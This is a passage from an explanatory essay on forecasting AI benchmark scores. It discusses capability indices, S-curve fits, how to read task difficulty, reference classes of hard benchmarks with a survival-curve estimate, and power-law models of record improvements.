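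Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) built on both papers and ran a backtest to see whether such a number improves forecasts of the best scores. They compared one-step methods, which fit an S-curve directly from release date or training compute to the score, with two-step methods. A two-step method first fits a straight line from date or compute to a capability number, using only frontier models. It then fits an S-curve from the capability number to the score, using all the models and assuming that frontier models follow the same curve as the rest. This second fit uses far more data than a curve fitted only to record scores.

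They tried two capability numbers: the first principal component and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Combining two starting points with three routes (direct, through Elo or through the principal component) gives six methods.

The data covered 38 models and six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and the hardest problems in MATH. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, to the first two to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth. The errors below are for frontier models only and are root-mean-square errors in percentage points, which give large misses extra weight.

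| Route to the score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

For forecasts that start from the release date, predicting the principal component first cut the error by about a third, from 12.5 points to 8.2. Predicting Elo ratings first helped a little less. But going from compute to Elo to the benchmark score was the worst of the six methods, so adding a step does not always help. The forecaster has to predict the capability number first, and an error in that prediction carries over into the benchmark forecast.

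Pimpale and colleagues also tested the second step separately, giving each method a model's true capability number to convert into a score. Across all models, frontier or not, the error was 6.8 points with the principal component and 8.0 with Elo. It was 14.6 when they used the release date instead of a capability number. General capability evidently predicts a model's score much better than release date does, which is unsurprising because small, cheap models come out alongside large ones.

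Pimpale and colleagues are cautious about this result. Few models are at the frontier, so the errors are noisy. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead. Almost all the models also predate reasoning training. A four-point difference between methods, on six benchmarks that tend to rise together, is decent evidence that the two-step method is worth using but weak evidence about the size of the benefit.

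For their own forecasts they chose the second-best method, which predicts Elo from date and then benchmark scores from Elo, because nearly every frontier model had an Elo rating while many lacked some of the benchmark scores. Standard principal component analysis needs a complete table of scores, but the model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* can work with a table that is four-fifths empty. A drawback of Elo is that a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool, and the pool keeps changing.

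A capability number also leaves out elicitation. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set-up, while the best public set-up with that model got 62%. At a steepness of 0.11, that gap equals 11 index points, or about nine months of progress. They therefore published separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, predicting 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026.

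### Skills that lag behind the scale

This approach treats a system's ability as one number, although a model can be good at programming and poor with images. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that this assumption is false and tests how accurate the predictions are despite it. On average, they account for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. The capability numbers also account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which were not part of the fit, compared with 62% for the median single benchmark.

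The prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability number predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which found that two numbers per model explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is close to general capability. The second, which he calls "Claudiness", is high for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

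The general scale also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit, and the current collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The growth of 14 points a year is an average over that collection, so a particular skill may be improving faster or slower.

A skill that lags behind general capability need not distort a forecast if the lag is regular. If models' ability with images always trails their general capability by 12 points, the fitted difficulty D of an image benchmark will be 12 points higher, which accounts for the lag. If that ability improves at half the pace of general capability, scores rise half as fast relative to general capability, and the fitted steepness a is halved. In both cases, a forecaster who estimates D and a from the benchmark's own scores can forecast correctly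 without knowing that the skill lags.

The forecast fails when the relationship between the index and the benchmark score changes, even if the index follows its trend perfectly. The invented benchmark from June 2026 has a difficulty of 168 and a steepness of 0.11. The best system at the time, at 162.5, would score 35% on it, and the trend gives 55% by the end of December. If the skill that the benchmark needs stops improving in June while everything else keeps improving, the score stays at 35%. If companies start training for that skill and it improves at twice the general pace, the score reaches about 73%.

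One remedy is to build the scale from benchmarks that draw on the same skill, though this leaves fewer scores to fit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests going back to extrapolating from a benchmark's own past scores when the benchmark seems to depend on unusual skills. If a new benchmark has neither past scores nor close relatives, the forecaster has to judge from the tasks which skills they need and how fast those skills are improving.

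## What the word "hard" leaves unspecified

Suppose a forecaster reads a benchmark's tasks and writes "this needs real expertise". She may be right, but a forecast needs a score on a date, and her description is consistent with many different curves of scores over time. She also hasn't specified who would find the tasks hard, or whether the scores so far already reflect that difficulty.

### One sentence, four forecasts

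In the worked example, the benchmark's best score rose from 20% to 35% in six months. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100% gives 71% after another twelve months. The forecaster might want to change that curve in at least four ways.

She could mean that further progress will start later. Perhaps models have solved the tasks that need little expertise and won't solve the others until a better generation arrives. If the score stays at 35% for nine months and then rises at its old pace, it reaches 44% by the deadline.

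She could mean a slower rise, because models pick up expertise gradually. If log-odds grow half as fast as before, the score reaches 54%.

She could mean a lower ceiling. If half the tasks need expertise that current training methods can't supply, scores will level off at 50%, at least until the methods change. An S-curve through the same two scores with a ceiling of 50% gives 48%.

Or she could mean that she is less sure, in which case her median stays at 71% and only the interval changes. With 300 tasks, resampling gave an 80% interval of 58% to 82%, and doubling its width in log-odds makes it 43% to 89%.

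| What "hard" means | 12 months on | 24 months on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the trend | 71% | 92% |
| Later start (nine-month pause) | 44% | 79% |
| Slower rise (half the pace) | 54% | 71% |
| Lower ceiling (50%) | 48% | 50% |
| Wider uncertainty | 71%, interval 43% to 89% | 92%, with a wider interval |

Her sentence contains no numbers, so the nine months, the half and the 50% are invented, and a different choice would move each forecast by many points. The order of the forecasts also depends on the deadline, because the pause gives a lower score than the slower rise after one year but a higher score after two. Waiting for more data may not show which she meant, because six months from now the slower rise and the lower ceiling would both put the score at about 44%.

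If a benchmark's scores start rising later on a capability scale, its difficulty parameter is higher, and if they rise more slowly, its steepness is lower. Someone who says only that a benchmark is hard hasn't said which of these parameters she would change.

### Hard for whom

"This needs real expertise" is a claim about people, and implies that the average person would fail the tasks and a specialist would pass them. Tasks can also be hard for specialists, as the three Fields medallists said of FrontierMath. But a question that combines medicine, law and statistics is hard for most experts simply because few people have studied all three, whereas a language model has probably trained on textbooks in each.

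Researchers can measure how difficult a problem is for today's models. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty as the share of a chosen group of models that get it wrong, and stresses that the result depends on the group. The same problem could have a difficulty of 1 for nine models from 2023 and 0.2 for nine from 2026.

A task is hard for models in general if no system of the current kind could do it, however much training it had. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests predicting stock prices and identifying hit songs as tasks that are hard for people and, as far as anyone knows, for AI too. Forecasters rarely have evidence that a benchmark's tasks are like this. They need to know how hard the tasks will be for the models that companies release before the deadline, and neither expert opinion nor current scores show that directly.

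### How well human difficulty predicts model difficulty

Different tasks have long been hard for people and for computers. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives the example of multiplying ten-digit numbers, which people struggle to do in their heads but computers could do in the 1950s. People can easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph, but algorithms did not match them until the 2010s. Moravec's paradox is the stronger claim that what is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested this claim, and that it seems true because researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, or hard for both.

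Studies that compare difficulty for people and for AI item by item mostly find a weak positive relationship. *RIDE* (2025) took 2,000 mathematics questions already rated for human difficulty and used the answers of 35 models to estimate how hard each question was for AI. The rank correlation was 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared models' chances of answering test questions correctly with the success rates of human test-takers. The closest match was on a set of reading questions, where the correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.56, depending on the model.

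Problems that are hard for people can be easy for models, and vice versa. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on 200 Dutch word puzzles and grouped them by how many of three human judgments were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three judgments got wrong, and a manual check found no single reason why. Weaker models still tended to do worse on the puzzles that people found hard. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 18% of those 43 puzzles and 47% of the ones that all three judgments got right.

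*M3Kang* (2026) found the opposite kind of failure on mathematics problems with figures, where models' accuracy did not fall steadily as the problems got harder for people. The easier problems mainly tested understanding of the picture, while the harder ones needed more abstract reasoning, which models can increasingly do without relying on the picture.

Test designers' difficulty labels can also fail to predict how models will score. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) labelled 406 questions on Indian financial regulation as easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of twelve models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a study of software that grades short written answers, found that agreement among human graders on a question did not predict how well models would grade it.

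Difficulty labels sometimes do predict how well a model performs. *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini problems from a standard university textbook. It solved about 90% of them, and its accuracy fell significantly from the easy problems to the hard ones. The closest match between human and model difficulty is in *BRIDGE* (2026), where the time people need accounts for 81% of the variation in model difficulty on METR's tasks. The match is probably this close partly because the tasks take people anywhere from seconds to many hours. Questions from a single exam differ much less, so other things that make a question hard for a model can easily outweigh those differences.

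A stronger model tends to solve nearly everything that a weaker one does, at least on *AutoformBench* (2026), which asks models to translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Nine models attempted 341 tasks, and in 30 of the 36 pairs of models, the higher-scoring model solved at least 95% of the tasks that the lower-scoring one had solved. Existing models' results are therefore probably a good guide to which tasks the next model will solve.

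Which items a model finds hard can change with the computing time it is given. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) used ten years of mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam and nationwide student error rates. Giving models more computing time changed both how many questions they solved and which ones, and some of the gains came on the questions students found hardest. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that models that fail the hardest items with little computing time will still fail them with more.

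### Counting the difficulty twice

A forecaster who starts from the trend and then lowers the forecast because the tasks are hard may be counting their difficulty twice. If the tasks need expertise, that is one reason the best score is 35% and not 80%. The recent 15-point gain came on the same tasks, so its pace also reflects their difficulty.

For the invented benchmark from June 2026, two systems' scores put the difficulty at 168 on Epoch AI's index, and the trend gave a forecast of 55% for the end of December. Suppose a forecaster reads the tasks, decides they are ten points harder than those of a typical benchmark, and raises the difficulty to 178. Her forecast falls to 29%. But the 168 was estimated from scores on these same tasks. If the tasks are harder than usual, they have already lowered the systems' scores and raised the estimate, so her adjustment counts the extra difficulty twice.

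The same goes for the argument that the easy tasks are gone. An S-curve already slows past its midpoint for that reason, so only a forecaster who extends a straight line needs to correct for it.

The more scores a benchmark has, the more information they already give about its difficulty. If it has none, a forecaster who judges the tasks to be hard can't be counting evidence that the scores already reflect. A best score of 0 out of 300 is compatible with almost any difficulty, so reading the tasks carefully can add a lot. Once ten record scores lie close to a curve, knowing that the tasks are hard adds very little. To forecast a departure from the curve, the forecaster needs a reason to think that the future will differ from the past.

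### What would be new information

One such reason is that the unsolved tasks need a skill that the solved ones did not. In *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), models scored between 0% and 11.2% at programming in esoteric languages, which are rare in training data. *EsoLang-Bench* attributes the low scores to scarce training data rather than to the difficulty of the problems, since models do well in less common mainstream languages such as Rust and can solve olympiad mathematics. If that is right, trends on other benchmarks would be a poor guide to this one, because its scores could stay low for years while general capability rises, or jump as soon as a company trains for it.

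A benchmark may also contain a block of tasks that no system has solved. Of the 341 tasks in *AutoformBench*, all nine models solved the same 129, some but not all solved another 153, and none solved the remaining 59. A total score doesn't show this split. If the 59 stay unsolved until the deadline, the best score cannot pass 83%. In the worked example, a ceiling of 83% lowers the forecast from 71% to 66%, a smaller cut than most people would make on hearing that no system had solved a sixth of the tasks. The forecaster also has to ask why those tasks remain unsolved. Some may be faulty and so will never add to a score, while others may be the next to be solved.

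A faulty answer key is also new information, because it lowers the ceiling without making any task harder. The forecaster can put the new ceiling into the formula.

### The designers choose the mix

Another objection applies to both trends and difficulty judgements. A percentage score has no natural unit, because the benchmark's builders decided how many easy and hard tasks to include. Suppose one model solves 90% of a set of easy tasks and 10% of a set of hard ones, and a later model solves 95% and 40%.

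| Mix of tasks | Earlier model | Later model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 74% | 84% | 10 points |
| Half and half | 50% | 67.5% | 17.5 points |
| 20% easy, 80% hard | 26% | 51% | 25 points |

The models are the same in every row, but the gain in the last row is two and a half times the gain in the first. The slope of a benchmark chart therefore depends on the designers' choice of tasks as well as on the speed of AI progress.

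Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) formalize this objection in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They treat a score as a model's success rate at each level of difficulty, averaged over the difficulties of the benchmark's tasks. They estimated the difficulty of every task in 25 popular benchmarks from models' results, and rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1. In ten of the 25, the tasks would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of that range to be evenly spread. Using an even spread as the standard is itself a choice, which they defend as neutral when nobody knows which difficulties matter most.

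Eight of the benchmarks also had a gap with no tasks in it that covered at least a tenth of the range. In the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, the five largest gaps covered about half the range. Such gaps are expected in a test of 30 questions, but HumanEval, which has 164, had one covering a sixth of the range. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement no wider than the largest gap can leave the score unchanged, no matter how many times the test is repeated.

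Trend extrapolation can still be useful for forecasting next year's score on a particular benchmark. The scale is arbitrary, but it is the one the forecaster has to predict, and the mix of difficulties stays fixed as long as the tasks do. However, a gap in that mix can make scores stall, at 50% for example, while models improve steadily, and an S-curve fitted before the stall would not predict it.

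The objection is more serious for the difficulty judgement, because forecasters often judge difficulty from a few sample tasks, which are likely to be the most impressive ones. In the first row of the table, the later model scores 84%, but a forecaster who had read only hard tasks might expect 40%. Forecasters should instead read tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

### Rating tasks before any scores exist

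Forecasters might do better if they had a systematic way to predict scores from reading tasks. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested how well people and models do this unaided. They collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and described each test without giving its name or score. Seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning each predicted 20 of the scores. They missed by 19.6 points on average, about two points less than if they had guessed the average score every time (21.7), though seven people is a small sample.

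GPT-5 did better, missing by about 15 points on the full collection, compared with 21 to 23 for always guessing the average. It was also well above chance at predicting which of two subsets of the same benchmark would get the higher score. This fits the general problem that difficulty judgements are more reliable about order than about size. Park and colleagues also examined the 100 largest errors in forecasting accuracy scores. In about a third of them, the model had stuck too closely to the score for random guessing, and in another third it had underestimated how mistakes build up over several steps.

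A more structured approach is to rate each task on several separate demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 rubrics for doing so. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with example tasks at every level. A puzzle about where a character will look for a marble someone has moved might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for working with quantities. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of them, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

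Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the items. For each model and demand, they estimated an ability, which is the level of that demand at which the model succeeds half the time on items where no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and got 62% of the relevant items right. Repeating the hardest of those items many times would push its score below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, so measuring ability partly answers the objection about the mix of items.

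They trained a separate classifier for each model. Each classifier takes an item's 18 ratings, plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the chance that the model answers correctly. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unseen tasks, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model they fine-tuned on the question text did equally well on familiar tasks but scored only 0.79 on unseen ones. On new benchmarks, the classifiers' predicted success rates were off by about four points on average, although the error on a single benchmark could be larger.

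These are good results for predictions made before a model has seen a benchmark, but the models had already attempted thousands of other items. Forecasting next year's best score would also require forecasting the abilities of next year's models. On new benchmarks, the classifier lost the most accuracy when predicting the results of reasoning models, which were some of the strongest in the study. Zhou and colleagues suspect that they had too few very hard items to show where those models fail.

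Other researchers have since built on the rubrics. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) converts the levels into estimated success rates for the world's population, so that "most people would fail" becomes a percentage. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses 18 rubrics of its own and warns that a 4 for one ability is not necessarily as demanding as a 4 for another. Adding the ratings into a single difficulty number would therefore be a mistake.

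The ratings can still make "this needs real expertise" more specific. Zhou and colleagues found that models' knowledge depends mostly on their size, while training them to reason at length improves their logical and quantitative reasoning. If a benchmark's items rate 5 for knowledge and 2 for reasoning, better reasoning training may do little for its scores, and the forecaster should look at how quickly companies are building larger models. If the ratings are reversed, she should look at how quickly reasoning training is improving.

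## How long earlier hard benchmarks lasted

A forecaster who thinks a benchmark is hard can turn that judgement into a number by using earlier benchmarks that had similarly low starting scores and were considered about as hard. She counts how many months models took to reach a given score on each one. These past cases are called a reference class. This way she doesn't have to predict which skills models will gain next, but her forecast can change a lot depending on which benchmarks she chooses.

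### Five benchmarks that started below 10%

MATH is the oldest of the five. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) reported a best score of 6.9%. They estimated that if accuracy kept rising with model size as it had so far, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%, so they concluded that large gains would require new algorithms.

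Fifteen months later, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, reported 50.3% with Minerva, a model with 540 billion parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues may still have been right that size alone would not be enough. Minerva had extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its solutions step by step, and took a majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem. With a single attempt it scored 33.6%. The argument about size was no help in predicting how soon somebody would combine such methods.

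Scores on MATH passed 80% in August 2023, again with a change in how the model worked. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (2023) reports 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code and was told to check its answers with it, compared with 42.2% for ordinary GPT-4.

Scores on SWE-bench started lower. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, found that the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of 2,294 real software problems, or 4.8% when given the files that needed editing. They also found that models could handle only the simplest problems, and expected this difficulty to make the benchmark useful for measuring progress in the long term.

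The later scores come from a different set of tasks, SWE-bench Verified. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains that OpenAI and the SWE-bench team created it because the original had vague problem descriptions and overly specific tests. The best valid score on it was 62% in December 2024. Companies reported scores of 80.9% for November 2025 and 87.6% for April 2026, according to the list *SWE-bench Verified* on There's AI For That. Epoch AI estimates that an experienced engineer could fix around 90% of the Verified problems in under an hour, so part of the rise since 2023 may come from the choice of problems.

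*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, with 2,500 questions from over a hundred subjects, designed to be the last broad academic test of its kind. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0%, and o3-mini scored 13.4% on the questions without images. But Phan, Gatti and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), all reported scores were still below 30% that September.

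AI systems saturated Tier 4 of FrontierMath faster. The best score was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% by June 2026. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. Astra then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The 5% score is for the original 50 problems, and the 97.6% score is for the 43 in the corrected version.

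ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best score at launch in March 2026 was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports two scores for Astra from the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with one that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure.

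| Benchmark | Launch and best score | Described at launch as | Passed 50% | Passed 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | March 2021, 6.9% | Needing new algorithms | June 2022, 15 months (majority vote) | August 2023, 29 months (code tool) |
| SWE-bench | October 2023, 1.96% | Beyond models, except for the simplest problems | By December 2024, 14 months (new task set) | November 2025, 25 months (new task set) |
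| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025, 8.0% | The last exam of its kind | Not by September 2025, 8 months | Not by September 2025, 8 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025, about 5% | FrontierMath's hardest problems | By June 2026, 11 months (task set corrected that month) | By June 2026, 11 months (task set corrected that month) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026, 0.50% | Solvable by people | September 2026, 6 months | Not by September 2026, 6 months (passed with OpenAI's features) |

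The dates are those of the first known score above the threshold, so the true crossing may have come earlier.

### Cases that have not reached the threshold

Humanity's Last Exam has no crossing date in the table, but it lasted at least eight months. Statisticians call such a case censored because the event had not happened by the last observation, and they don't know whether or when it happened later. A forecaster who left out every censored case would underestimate how long benchmarks last.

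A survival curve handles this by using each benchmark for as long as somebody observed it. "Survival" here means staying below 50%. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, starts at 100%. Each time a benchmark passes 50%, the forecaster multiplies the current value by the share of benchmarks still under observation that did not pass. A censored benchmark counts until its last observation, then leaves the calculation without lowering the curve.

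| Months after launch | Event | Under observation just before | Estimated share still below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | ARC-AGI-3 passes | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 8 | Last observation of Humanity's Last Exam | 4 | 80% |
| 11 | FrontierMath Tier 4 passes | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 14 | SWE-bench passes | 2 | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |
| 15 | MATH passes | 1 | 0% |

Suppose scores on a new benchmark start at 5% and the forecaster thinks it belongs with these five. The curve shows a 53% chance that scores will not have passed 50% after twelve months, so she forecasts a 47% chance that they will pass it within a year.

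For the 80% threshold, ARC-AGI-3 and Humanity's Last Exam are censored before any benchmark passes. Three cases remain when Tier 4 passes at 11 months, so the curve falls to 67%, and the chance of passing 80% within a year is 33%. Together, the two curves give rough probabilities for the best score after a year: 53% that it is below 50%, 14% that it is between 50% and 80%, and 33% that it is above 80%.

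She can also update the forecast as time passes. If the new benchmark is still below 50% after eight months, the chance that it stays there until month twelve is 53/80, or about 67%. That leaves a 33% chance that it passes 50% in the next four months.

### How much five cases can support

Five cases are too few to support a figure as precise as 47%. A standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of passing 50% within a year runs from about 14% to 93%. Even that range holds only if the five are a random sample of similar benchmarks.

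Adding one more benchmark can also change the estimate noticeably. The table leaves out ARC-AGI-2, the version before ARC-AGI-3, which is an obvious candidate. A benchmark that passed 50% within a year would raise the estimate to nearly 60%, while one that took longer than 15 months would lower it to 38%. The choice of harness matters about as much. Accepting Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 raises the chance of passing 80% within a year from 33% to 47%.

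The end of the curve is the least reliable part. It reaches zero at 15 months only because MATH, the slowest benchmark with a known date, passed 50% then. A benchmark could still stay below 50% for two years.

The curve also treats a month in 2021 the same as a month in 2026, although the four known lifetimes get shorter in order of launch, from 15 months to 14, 11 and 6. Faster progress in general may explain some of this, since growth in Epoch AI's capability index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. If the slower rate also held in 2021 and 2022, the frontier rose about 10 points while MATH stayed below 50%, and about 14 points while SWE-bench did. At 15 points a year, those gains would take eight and eleven months. All four benchmarks would then have passed 50% within a year, and the survival curve would give a new one a 100% chance of doing the same. Four cases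 can't justify that much confidence, but they suggest that 47% is too low if progress continues at its recent pace.

A benchmark's starting score is of limited use in predicting how long it will last. ARC-AGI-3 started at 0.50%, the lowest of the five, and passed 50% soonest. In log-odds, it had to rise twice as far as MATH to reach 50%, but MATH took two and a half times as long. A forecaster who used only benchmarks that started at 4% to 6% would have a single case, with little reason to think it a better match than the others.

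### Which benchmarks end up in the reference class

The five are not a random sample, because benchmark builders usually aim just beyond what current models can do. Jimenez and colleagues say that tasks must be hard enough to stump existing models but easy to check. Few people build a test that models will fail for twenty years, because it would be of little use for comparing them.

Humanity's Last Exam applied this aim to each question. Contributors tested their questions on several leading models and could submit only those the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for human review. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are therefore "partially by design".

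This kind of filter makes the launch score a poor guide to difficulty. It removes questions the tested models happened to get right, and keeps some they missed by bad luck or because of a weakness the next model may not share. If a filtered and an unfiltered benchmark both start at 5%, scores will probably rise faster on the filtered one. MATH took its problems from existing competitions, so its 6.9% isn't quite comparable to the 8.0% on Humanity's Last Exam.

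Models saturate some benchmarks so quickly that these are never counted among the hard ones. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI intended MirrorCode to be very hard. It requires a model to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, yet models had saturated many of its early tasks before its release. If designers replace such tasks with harder ones, scores on the published benchmark start low, and the record omits the tasks that lasted only a few months.

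Slow benchmarks can also be missing from the data because researchers stop reporting results on them. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the rest combined.

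Scores on a benchmark may stay low because few people have tried to raise them. Famous benchmarks attract more effort, which could make them saturate sooner, but the evidence for this is weak. Akhtar and colleagues found that heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated on average, but the link was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the benchmarks' age. But most of the 60 benchmarks they studied were already widely used, so they could not compare famous benchmarks with little-used ones.

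### Benchmarks that lasted for years

Ott and colleagues also sorted score histories by shape, using those with at least five results spread over a year or more. Of 1,079 histories, 460 showed steady growth and 378 levelled off early. The other 241, about 22%, stayed flat or nearly flat for a long time and then rose sharply, as PROTEINS did. A forecaster looking at one of these benchmarks during the flat period would have had some reason to call it hard, and her forecast would have done well until the year of the jump.

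The 378 that levelled off are harder to interpret. They may have reached their ceiling, researchers may have lost interest, or models may have been unable to do the remaining tasks. Only the last is evidence that difficulty can hold scores down for years.

A more recent example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions released at the end of 2023. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI dates its saturation to the winter of 2025 and attributes how long it lasted to the effort put into it, with several experts reviewing each question. But GPQA doesn't fit this reference class well, because it is a multiple-choice test on which guessing alone earns far more than 5%. Scores on adversarial CIFAR-10, a test of recognising deliberately altered images, also improved more slowly than forecasters expected.

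Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI, whose first version dates from 2019, among the expert-written benchmarks that had not saturated despite long exposure. The ARC Prize Foundation has since verified a score of 98% on that version for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By Akhtar and colleagues' measure, about 55% of benchmarks over five years old were saturated, compared with 43% of those from the last two years. Many old benchmarks can therefore still separate the leading models, although scores on them may still be high.

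Forgotten cases could change the survival curve substantially. Adding three benchmarks that stayed below 50% for more than 15 months lowers the chance of passing within a year from 47% to 27%. A forecaster can't know how many such cases she has missed, but she can look for them before using the curve. She should choose cases by a rule, such as including every benchmark in a given database that started below 10%, because the ones she remembers are likely to be those whose scores rose dramatically.

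A forecaster should also check that the new benchmark is the same kind of test as the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that benchmarks made of short, text-only, easily graded tasks that experts can do are obsolete. It suggests dropping at least one of these features, for example by using mathematics problems that nobody has solved. A benchmark of open research problems may last much longer or shorter than exam-style benchmarks did, so their record is weak evidence about it.

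### A base rate from the size of each improvement

A forecaster can also look at how much each new record improves on the previous one. Erdil and Sevilla built an early model of this in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023). They began with speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, because it has much longer series of records than AI does. Across 1,731 world records in 25 categories, the improvements shrank in a regular way as records accumulated.

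They then fitted a similar model to AI benchmarks. If g is the gain in log-odds from a benchmark's t-th improvement, the model is

ln(g) = α + β ln(t) + random error

Each benchmark has its own α, drawn from a distribution that all the benchmarks share. This helps when a benchmark has only two or three improvements, because its estimate also draws on data from the others. The average α was −1.545 and β was −0.573, so a typical first improvement adds 0.21 to the log-odds, the second 0.14 and the tenth 0.06.

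To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla held back the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicted it from the earlier ones. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. That is good evidence that gains on AI benchmarks tend to shrink from one record to the next. But the forecast of no improvement was easy to beat, because every case in the test was an actual improvement and so the forecast was bound to be too low.

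The test could not settle how the gains shrink, because a version in which they fall exponentially had almost the same average error, 10.8%. Erdil and Sevilla also infer that the benchmarks were far from saturation, because with β above −1 the gains add up without limit and the error rate approaches zero. They suspect that most benchmarks have a ceiling below 100%, in which case gains would have to shrink faster near it. They saw no sign of this faster shrinking in their data, which end in November 2021.

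Under the model, about one improvement in fifty should be ten times the size of recent ones. Minerva's result on MATH, which came after the period the data cover, provides a check. It raised the published record from 6.9% to 50.3%, a gain of 2.6 in log-odds. If that counts as the benchmark's first improvement, the probability of a gain at least that large is about 1 in 60 under the model. One such jump doesn't refute the model, particularly since MATH is famous partly because of it.

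For AI benchmarks, Erdil and Sevilla modelled the size of improvements but not their timing, so anyone forecasting a score for a particular date has to assume how many records will be set by then. Occasional large jumps make the average gain about twice the typical one. If a benchmark starts at 5% and gets a new record every two months, six average gains add about 1.4 in log-odds, which puts the score at about 18% after a year.

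The survival curve gives the same benchmark a 47% chance of being above 50% by then. Erdil and Sevilla's collection is far larger and doesn't depend on which benchmarks became famous, but it predates every crossing in the table. For a well-known benchmark launched in 2026, the five recent cases are probably the better guide to the pace of progress, though they are too few to give a precise probability. For an obscure one that few companies will try to improve on, 18% may be closer.

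## Difficulty measured in human working time

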